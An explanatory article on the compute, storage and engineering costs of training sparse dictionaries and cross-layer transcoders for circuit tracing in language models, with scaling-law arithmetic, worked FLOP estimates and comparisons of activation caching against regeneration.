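# The compute and engineering cost of sparse dictionary learning and circuit tracing on large language models

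## What is trained, and what has to be paid for

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for breaking a neural network's internal activity into many simpler units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Circuit tracing then works out which of those units led a language model to a particular output. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Both leave the language model under study, called the subject model, unchanged. Researchers train a second network, the dictionary, on the subject model's activity, and this network is also large when the subject model is large.

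### Why neurons are not enough

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, each of which reads this vector and adds to it. Within a layer, the attention block moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately with many neurons. The vector that a layer produces for one token is called an activation.

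The example used throughout what follows comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person would, or it might have memorised the sentence, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

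Looking for a single "Texas" neuron mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by making each concept a direction spread across many neurons. This can work because only a few concepts are present at any one token. A dictionary is an attempt to recover those directions. Its learned units are called latents, and "feature" is best kept for the concept that a latent may or may not match.

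### From sparse autoencoder to attribution graph

The simplest dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and rebuilds it from a few of its $n$ latents, where $n$ (the dictionary's width) is usually much larger than $d$. An encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. A decoder then adds up one vector $v_i$ per latent, weighted by that latent's activity:

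$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, v_i$$

The vectors and biases all come from training. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised this loss:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|v_i\|$$

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises latent activations, so training pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ most active latents and zeroes the rest.

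Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the share of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, so an FVU of 100% means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time. A larger L0 lowers the FVU but leaves a person with more latents to read. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had an L0 below 300 and an FVU of at most 35%. In the largest, which had about 34 million latents, fewer than one latent in 100,000 was active on a given token.

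Good reconstruction and sparsity scores are only a proxy for a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent and still have no useful structure. Someone therefore has to check the latents themselves, which takes work beyond training.

At the token "Dallas", an SAE might reconstruct the activation from a latent for mentions of Dallas, another for Texas, and a couple of hundred more. These latents show what is present in the activation, but not how "Texas" got there. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. Because its output is a weighted sum of latents, the direct effect of one latent on a later one is linear, and researchers can calculate it.

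A per-layer transcoder (PLT) serves one layer, so covering a model takes one for each. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the vector of latent activities at layer $\ell'$, the CLT's prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

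If six successive MLP blocks all strengthen the "Texas" direction, a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) may need a separate latent for each block. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can cover all six with one latent, which makes the explanation much shorter, but each CLT latent needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used CLTs to build attribution graphs. An attribution graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the latents active on them and the candidate output tokens, and its edges are the direct effects of one node on another, with the attention patterns held fixed at the values the subject model produced. Whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild goes into error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that runs through latents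 and not through error nodes. For a sense of scale, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a CLT with an FVU of 27% and an average replacement score of 0.617. The remaining 38% of the influence on the output starts in error nodes. (Its L0 is 360, but that counts all 36 layers together, or 10 latents per layer. Anyone comparing L0 figures should check which count a paper uses.)

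For the Dallas prompt, the graph from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues has a path from "Dallas" latents through "Texas" latents to latents that promote the word "Austin". Another path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to the same latents. The graph also has a shortcut, so the model seems both to take the two steps and to have something like a memorised answer.

But a graph describes the dictionary's imitation of the subject model, and the imitation may use different steps from the model. To check this, the researchers intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents and had little effect on the "say a capital" latents. Replacing the "Texas" latents with "California" latents, found with a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to Sacramento.

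The result has held up on open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from five organisations found the same intermediate step, and the same kind of shortcut, in Google's Gemma 2 2B. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for describing attribution graphs automatically, used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a group of nodes labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93%. This would be expected if the model had already identified the state and the steering then removed the instruction to name its capital.

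### The stages of a project

Getting from a subject model to a tested graph takes six stages, and they draw on quite different resources.

1. Run the subject model over a large body of text to produce activations. This takes FLOPs (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) and chips with enough memory to hold the model.
2. Store the activations, or stream them straight into training. Storage takes disk and network capacity: Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put one billion tokens from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 130 terabytes. Streaming through a small buffer avoids most of the disk, but the subject model then has to keep running while the dictionary trains.
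3. Train the dictionary. This takes FLOPs, roughly in proportion to the width times the number of training tokens. It also takes chip memory, for the dictionary's parameters and for the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps on each of them. A dictionary too large for one chip adds network traffic, because the chips must exchange partial results at every step.
4. Label and evaluate the latents. The main expense here is usually calls to another language model, which reads text on which a latent is active and writes or grades a description. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade examples on a scale from 0 to 3. Gao and colleagues found that using GPT-4 to check whether descriptions were too broad was extremely expensive, and fell back on a cheaper method based on word patterns.
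5. Build attribution graphs. Most of the cost is backward passes through the subject model, and it grows with the number of active latents in the prompt. The chips also need room for the dictionary.
6. Read the graphs and test them. The tests are cheap runs of the subject model with some latents altered. The reading takes staff time. Even after software has pruned the weak nodes, Ameisen and colleagues often had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges left, and they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

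In the last stage, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a team can expect to work through around four graphs for each useful one.

The first four stages only have to be done once if a team gets its settings right the first time. The last two must be repeated for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues defend the large up-front investment in the CLT on the grounds that later graphs reuse it. A group with access to a published dictionary can begin at stage five. Many people have done so on Neuronpedia, a public website where they don't need their own chips. Its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

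### How far the work has scaled

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and focused their detailed analysis on a dictionary of 4,096. They found that more training data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret, an early hint that money would go toward training on more data.

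By May 2024 the same group at Anthropic had moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on its middle layer. The largest was 256 times as wide as the group's largest from the previous year. But about 65% of its latents were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million in use.

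In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which left about 15 million working latents, more than in the earlier dictionary, which was twice as wide. Width is therefore a poor guide to what a project got for its computation.

These SAEs each covered a single layer, but tracing a circuit requires every layer. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues described CLTs that spanned whole models. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, using about 3 billion tokens, and up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using about 16 billion. These counts are not directly comparable with the 34 million SAE latents of the year before, because each CLT latent has many decoder vectors instead of one. Anthropic has also not disclosed the size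 of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much compute its SAEs required.

The first open CLTs were for small models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a replication study on open models, lists two CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, with 426,000 and 2.5 million latents, and one for Llama 3.2 1B with 524,000. Bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025) added CLTs for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In March 2026, Draye, Palit and colleagues released a training library and reported its running times in *CLT-Forge* (2026). Training their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, which had 65,536 latents per layer, on 307 million tokens took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 141 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour on one chip).

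In November 2026 Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, published the weights of a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters. The CLT has 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers, or about 1.2 million in total, and was trained on 3.2 billion tokens. They say they lacked the compute to train a larger one, because a CLT's decoder grows with the square of the number of layers. Open transcoders without the cross-layer connections already exist for larger models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses sets of them for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion.

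## The arithmetic of training one dictionary

An SAE or PLT for a single layer is a very simple network, so a few multiplications give a decent estimate of the compute it needs. The total is the compute for training the dictionary plus the compute for running the subject model to produce activations. Which of the two is larger depends mostly on the dictionary's width.

### The cost of one token

The encoder has one vector of $d$ numbers for each of its $n$ latents, and so does the decoder. The biases are too few to matter, so the dictionary has about $2nd$ parameters. The same count holds for a PLT, because an MLP block's input and output are both as long as the residual stream. (An SAE on the neurons inside the MLP would cost more. Templeton and colleagues gave this as one reason for working on the residual stream.)

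For each token, the forward pass multiplies a number by every parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 FLOPs per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token:

$$C_{\text{dict}} \approx 6 \times 2nd = 12nd$$

The 6-FLOP rule for training language models also fits SAEs. The training step that Gao and colleagues describe has six matrix products of the same size, each of which takes $2nd$ FLOPs. One of the six has a shortcut, so the total of $12nd$ is if anything slightly high. This total also doesn't include any savings from sparse kernels, which compute only with the active latents.

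The subject model needs only a forward pass, at 2 FLOPs per parameter, and it can stop at the layer under study. If the layers up to that point have $P_\ell$ parameters between them, then

$$C_{\text{model}} \approx 2P_\ell$$

This leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors, since looking up a row takes almost no compute. It also leaves out attention's comparisons between token positions, which add a few percent on texts of around a thousand tokens.

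### Where the dictionary overtakes the subject model

Gemma 2 2B has an activation size of 2,304 and 26 layers, each with about 78 million parameters. Suppose a team trains an SAE on activations from after layer 13, halfway through the model. The first 13 layers have about 1 billion parameters, so producing one activation takes about 2 billion FLOPs, regardless of the SAE's width. The figures in the table are calculated from the two formulas, not measured.

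| Width | Dictionary parameters | Dictionary FLOPs per token | Subject model FLOPs per token | Dictionary's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 75 million | 0.45 billion | 2.0 billion | 18% |
| 73,000 | 340 million | 2.0 billion | 2.0 billion | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 4.8 billion | 29 billion | 2.0 billion | 93% |

Running Gemma takes more than four-fifths of the compute when the dictionary has 16,384 latents, but almost none of it at a million latents, when the dictionary has nearly twice as many parameters as Gemma.

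An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOPs per second on the 16-bit numbers normally used in training. At 40% utilisation (the share of the peak that a run achieves), 4 billion tokens would take about 7 H100-hours for the narrow SAE and about 87 for the wide one. The second SAE is 64 times as wide but needs only about 12 times as many H100-hours, because Gemma uses the same amount of compute in both runs.

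Setting the two costs equal gives the crossover width:

$$n^* = \frac{P_\ell}{6d}$$

Halfway through Gemma 2 2B, the crossover is about 73,000 latents. It rises in proportion to depth, from about 5,600 after the first layer to 146,000 after the last. It also rises with the size of the subject model. Halfway through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has an activation size of 4,096, it is around 142,000.

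These figures assume that each run of the subject model serves one dictionary. But a single pass produces activations for every layer, which can be used to train the full set of PLTs for circuit tracing. Running all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B takes about 4 billion FLOPs per token, and dividing that among 26 PLTs lowers the crossover to about 5,600 latents per layer. At 16,384 latents per layer, the PLTs take about three-quarters of the compute, so a team that wants to trace circuits can assume that the dictionaries will take most of the compute at almost any useful width.

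Reusing activations moves the crossover in the same direction. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on a fixed store of activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, going over the same store many times. With 16,000 latents and a budget of 1.28 billion training tokens, 20 million distinct activations were enough to come within half a percentage point of the best variance explained. The subject model therefore had to process 64 times fewer tokens. The SAE still had to train on all 1.28 billion, however, and by the formulas above the total compute falls only about 8.5-fold. At 128,000 latents the store has to be eight times larger and the SAE is a bigger part of the cost, so the saving shrinks to a factor of 1.8. (They did not time any of these runs from end to end.)

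### Splitting a budget between width and tokens

The compute needed to train a dictionary grows with both its width and the number of training tokens, so on a fixed compute budget, a wider dictionary must be trained on fewer tokens.

Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* treated choosing an SAE's width and number of training steps for a given amount of compute as a standard machine learning problem. The team trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They varied both quantities, held the other settings fixed, and looked for the pair with the lowest loss at each level of compute. They warned that at large enough scales, a lower loss might no longer mean a more useful SAE.

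Templeton and colleagues then ran the same kind of sweep on Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute cut it by about the same proportion. The best width and number of steps also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They used the sweep to choose how long to train their SAE with 34 million latents.

Choosing the settings this way did not prevent dead latents. Their share rose from about 2% in the SAE with 1 million latents to 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the largest. Under dense arithmetic, a dead latent requires as many FLOPs as a live one.

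Gao and colleagues object on principle to choosing a width this way. People want a low loss from a language model because they use its predictions, but they use an SAE for its latents. A wider SAE can reach a given error more easily, so comparing errors across widths is not a fair test of the latents. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs to convergence, the point where further training barely reduces the error.

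The number of tokens to convergence grew with the width to the power 0.6 for OpenAI's small model GPT-2 small, and to the power 0.65 for GPT-4. In one sweep it went from about 1 billion tokens at 2,048 latents to as many as 8 billion at 65,536, depending on the learning rate. Since compute is width times tokens, the compute to convergence on GPT-4 grows as

$$C \propto n \times n^{0.65} = n^{1.65}$$

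A dictionary ten times as wide then takes about 45 times as much compute to train. Ten times the compute allows about 4 times the width and 2.5 times the tokens. Width also grew faster than tokens in Anthropic's sweeps, even though the two groups had different targets.

Gao and colleagues say they lacked the compute to train OpenAI's largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, to convergence, and stopped at 40 billion tokens. Extrapolating with the sweep's exponents suggests that convergence would have taken 200 to 300 billion tokens, though this is a rough guess from much smaller SAEs.

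They also point out that the exponent can't stay below 1 forever. Each token trains only the few latents active on it, so if the token count grows more slowly than the width, the average latent gets less training as dictionaries widen, and eventually almost none.

### What extra width buys

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs to convergence on GPT-4 and fitted one formula for their error, which is essentially the FVU, as a function of the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$.

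$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

It is easier to read with $k$ fixed. At 32 active latents it becomes

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The first term shrinks by about 11% each time the dictionary's width doubles, and the second does not depend on width. The formula gives an error of 47% at 32,768 latents, 36% at a million, 30% at 16 million and 25% at a billion, and no width would bring it below 20%. The fit covers dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so the figures for a million and above are extrapolations.

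Allowing more active latents lowers the floor slightly and makes the error fall faster as width increases. The exponent rises from 0.163 to about 0.22 at 128 active latents.

Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, dictionaries trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more total latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added.

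They made a separate fit for SAEs trained to the best error for a given amount of compute, with compute $C$ measured as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4 (the main training run on text):

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

The experiments used up to around a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, where the formula gives an error of about 24% of the variance. Using as much compute to train one SAE for one layer as was used to pretrain GPT-4 ($C = 1$) would still give an error of about 15%, if the trend held that far, which nobody has tested.

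The width exponent is similar for quite different data. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports results for SAEs trained on embeddings (single vectors that each summarise a whole text) of astrophysics and machine learning abstracts. The error fell as a power of width, with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18 that again increased with the number of active latents.

CLTs seem to behave in much the same way. Zhuo and colleagues varied the width of their CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base from 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer, and separately varied the L0 budget from 5 to 20 active latents per layer. They found

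$$\mathrm{FVU} \propto n^{-0.16} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

Doubling the width cuts the error by about 11%, and doubling the L0 budget cuts it by about 9%. TopK holds L0 fixed, which made it possible to compare the two effects. With JumpReLU, which Anthropic used for its CLTs, L0 drifts as the width changes, so a change in error reflects both effects.

An 11% cut per doubling sounds reasonable until one asks for a large improvement. Halving the error takes

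$$2^{1/0.16} \approx 76$$

times the width. Their CLT with an FVU of 27% has 32,768 latents per layer, so getting to 13.5% would take about 2.5 million per layer, or 90 million in all. The dictionary would need 76 times the compute if the number of tokens stayed the same. If the tokens also had to grow with width to the power 0.65, as they did for SAEs on GPT-4, the factor would be nearly 1,300. Raising the L0 budget instead would take about 200 times as many active latents, or some 2,000 per layer, and nobody could read the resulting graphs.

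Even these estimates are probably optimistic. Zhuo and colleagues measured a fourfold range of widths, and the calculation extrapolates another 76-fold beyond it. Their power law also has no floor on the error, whereas Gao and colleagues found that adding one substantially improved their fits. Under the GPT-4 formula with 32 active latents, halving the error of a dictionary with 32,768 latents takes about 6 billion latents, roughly 200,000 times as many, and no number of latents would halve the error of a dictionary with a million.

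### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

People want tens of millions of latents, even though the extra width improves reconstruction so little, because a wider dictionary covers more rare concepts. A latent for a rare concept barely changes the average error, because the concept seldom comes up, but it may be the latent that someone needs.

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had latents in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a prompt that named a concept, took the five latents most active on the final token, and had Claude describe each one. A human rater then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the SAE with 34 million latents.

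They then repeated the exercise with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents, or about one occurrence in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE, which had 12 million live latents. When the team rescaled each SAE's results by its number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided.

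This is good evidence for the rule that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should take about a billion live latents. But the SAE's training text was similar to Claude's, so the experiment can't separate concepts that the SAE rarely encountered from concepts that Claude represents weakly. A missing latent also doesn't mean that the information is missing from the reconstruction, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

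Some of the extra latents in a wider SAE also represent finer distinctions within existing concepts. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other latents represent new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents in the two larger SAEs that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) connects this to the scaling laws with a theoretical model that treats training as allocating latents to features. If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most common features. If the feature of rank $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the features left out contribute a total error proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, a power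 law like those measured in practice. An exponent of 0.16 would correspond to frequencies falling as $i^{-1.16}$. This is close to Zipf's law for language, in which the word of rank $i$ occurs about $1/i$ as often as the most common word.

Learning rarer concepts requires more data as well as more width. If a concept must appear in the training data a fixed number of times before the SAE can learn it, the number of training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Templeton and colleagues point out. Compute then grows with the square of the width, so learning concepts ten times as rare takes a hundred times as much compute.

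The convergence results gave a lower exponent of 1.65, probably because the error levels off once the SAE has learned the common concepts, while latents for rare ones still need training. Koriagin and colleagues offer some support for the steeper rule. At their largest budget, the number of distinct activations needed to reach the plateau roughly doubled each time the width doubled, from at least 20 million at 16,000 latents to at least 160 million at 128,000.

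Repeating the same activations does not help with concepts that never appear among them. If a concept has probability $p$ of occurring at each token, a store of $U$ independent activations misses it with probability

$$(1-p)^U$$

A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has about an 85% chance of being absent from a store of 160 million activations. A store large enough to give a low average error can therefore be far too small for rare concepts.

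Training an SAE with a billion latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B would take about 28 trillion FLOPs per token. If the SAE needed 1,000 examples of a concept to learn it (the 1,000 is a guess), training would take a trillion tokens and about $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs by the 6-FLOP rule. The dictionary would therefore take around 900 times as much compute as the model, or 90 times if 100 examples were enough. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and that finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

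### What stays unexplained

Even the largest dictionaries have substantial reconstruction error. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Missing rare concepts account for some of this, and more width would help with those. The floor in the scaling laws suggests that something else is also going on. Koriagin and colleagues found one too, in SAEs with 32 active latents on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, as

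$$\mathrm{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\, D^{-0.486} - 0.440\, N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

$D$ is the width and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of training activations, with repeated ones given less weight. The formula matches the reported measurements if $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions. With unlimited width and data, 24% of the variance would remain unexplained, compared with 20% in the GPT-4 formula for the same number of active latents.

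The agreement is encouraging, but the two fits have very different width exponents, 0.486 and 0.163. Koriagin and colleagues covered only an eightfold range of widths, which makes it hard to distinguish a slow approach to a low floor from a fast approach to a high one. A floor at this sparsity seems fairly likely, but its exact height is uncertain.

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tries to separate these possibilities by dividing the error of SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into features absent from the dictionary, a part that a linear function of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. New SAEs had more trouble learning the nonlinear part, so it probably contains fewer features that a wider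 dictionary would capture. It still harms the subject model's next-token prediction in proportion to its size.

A wider dictionary could also use its extra latents on concepts it already covers. Some features may be manifolds, with values spread continuously around a circle or over another curved surface. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that they could use dozens of latents, each covering a short arc, with each added latent lowering the loss slightly. If common features in a language model have this shape, an SAE may reduce its loss more by dividing them more finely than by learning rare features. In one simulation with a single very common feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

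It is unclear whether real SAEs do this, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a language model's features. Encouragingly, Michaud and colleagues also found that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss, and the SAEs did not divide up the surface.

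## Collecting, storing and shuffling activations

Activations take up thousands of times as much space as the text they come from, which makes it hard to choose between saving them to disk and generating them during training.

### How much space activations take

For $T$ tokens, $L$ layers, $v$ vectors per layer, an activation size of $d$ and $b$ bytes per number, the storage needed is

$$S = T \times L \times v \times d \times b$$

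An SAE on one layer needs one vector per token. A transcoder needs two, the MLP block's input and its output, and circuit tracing needs both at every layer.

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and an activation size of 2,048. Storing two activation vectors per layer at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number takes $16 \times 2 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 = 131{,}072$ bytes per token, or 131 TB for one billion tokens. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey et al.) gives a consistent figure of more than 130 TB. The text itself would take about 4 GB.

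Two larger projects allow further checks. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and stored the activations as 32-bit values. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The table shows all reported sizes converted to decimal units, and Kimi's activations are assumed to be 16-bit values.

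| Activations | Tokens | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MLP inputs and outputs, all layers | 1 billion | 131 TB | over 130 TB |
| Gemma 2 9B, one place in one layer | 8 billion | 115 TB | about 110 TB |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three places in every layer | 8 billion per model | 20 PB | about 19 PB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | 3 billion | 43 TB | about 33 TB, compressed |

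All of Gemma Scope took about 20 PiB (22.5 PB). The extra storage went to longer runs for the widest SAEs, some SAEs for Gemma 2 27B, and a reserve of spare tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers all sizes of Gemma 3 and required about 110 PB, nearly five times as much. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and an activation size of 5,376, so it would account for about half the storage across the five sizes if each model used the same number of tokens.

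Kimi's 33 TB covers only one layer. Tracing circuits over the same 3 billion tokens would require two vectors per token from each of 61 layers, or about 5.2 PB before compression.

Goodfire modified SGLang, a program for running large models efficiently, to collect activations at this scale. Each eight-chip machine processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten machines finished in about six hours, or 480 chip-hours, while a simpler approach would have taken closer to a week. SGLang merges unrelated texts into one batch and splits long texts, so Goodfire's code had to match each activation vector to its token. The code also copied activations to spare memory on the chip first, so that the model could keep running during the slower transfer to disk.

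Saving activations from every layer takes no more FLOPs than saving only the last layer's, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it multiplies network traffic by the number of layers.

### Saving activations or generating them again

Saved activations, usually called a cache, are useful mainly when a team trains several dictionaries on them. Without a cache, $R$ dictionaries cost

$$R\,(C_{\text{model}} + C_{\text{dict}})$$

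per token, if the subject model runs again for each. With a cache they cost

$$C_{\text{model}} + R\,C_{\text{dict}}$$

Caching activations cuts total compute by a factor of 2.9 when training five SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations from halfway through Gemma 2 2B. It saves about 5% for five SAEs with a million latents, because training the SAEs themselves then takes most of the compute.

A team can also save this compute without a cache by training all the dictionaries at once. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training SAEs for all the chosen layers of a model simultaneously from a buffer of a million tokens. But the team must then choose every setting in advance. Lieberum and colleagues preferred a cache because they wanted to retrain SAEs at will and vary the sparsity separately from other settings.

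If time matters more than FLOPs, the break-even point depends on the speed of the disks. Suppose that generating a batch takes $g$ seconds, building its part of the cache takes $w$, and reading it back takes $r$. The cache is then faster after

$$R = \frac{w}{g - r}$$

uses. *CLT-Forge* reports that cached reads were faster than generating activations on the fly, and that building the cache on several workers in parallel lowered the break-even point. (Parallel workers reduce the waiting time but not the number of chip-hours.)

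Caching activations could have saved little compute in training the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B. Running Llama over the roughly 300 million training tokens takes about 0.4 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and the whole training run took about 140 H100-hours. Even at 4% utilisation, generating the activations would have used only about 3% of the total.

Storage can cost more than the compute it saves. At assumed prices of $20 per terabyte per month for cloud storage and $2.50 an hour for an H100, keeping the 131 TB of Llama activations costs about $2,600 a month, while regenerating them takes 1.4 H100-hours, or less than $5. Cloud companies also charge for moving data out. At an assumed 8 cents per gigabyte, transferring the 131 TB to a university's own chips would cost over $10,000. Lindsey and colleagues therefore advise anyone who caches activations in the cloud to use chips there too, and suggest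 that most researchers use a small buffer.

Lieberum and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about storage. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. At the prices above, storing the 8 billion activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B for ten days would cost about $770, and regenerating them would cost about $230. Google owns its disks and presumably pays much less for storage than cloud customers, and its models may have run well below 40% utilisation. Lieberum and colleagues say that the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure, but they expect storage to be cheaper in general. That seems wrong for a group that rents everything.

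Storing activations rather than recomputing them is somewhat more worthwhile for larger models. The space needed to store a token's activations grows with $L \times d$, while the compute needed to process the token grows roughly with $L \times d^2$, so each stored byte saves more computation as $d$ increases.

A cache is also only useful if the disks can supply activations as fast as training uses them. Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,000 latents on batches of 4,096 activations. Each batch took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which works out to 91,000 activations per second. Each activation is 14,336 bytes, so the disks have to deliver 1.3 GB per second for this one SAE. The team spread the reading over several servers, each responsible for part of the data, and let many training jobs draw from the same servers. Jobs that fell behind or crashed could catch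 up when the servers looped through the data again.

### Making the cache smaller

Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the size of the cache. *CLT-Forge* does this by dividing all the numbers from a layer by a common scale factor and rounding them to integers. It then compresses the result with zstd, a general-purpose compression program. Together, the two steps reduce storage by a factor of up to 3.6, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

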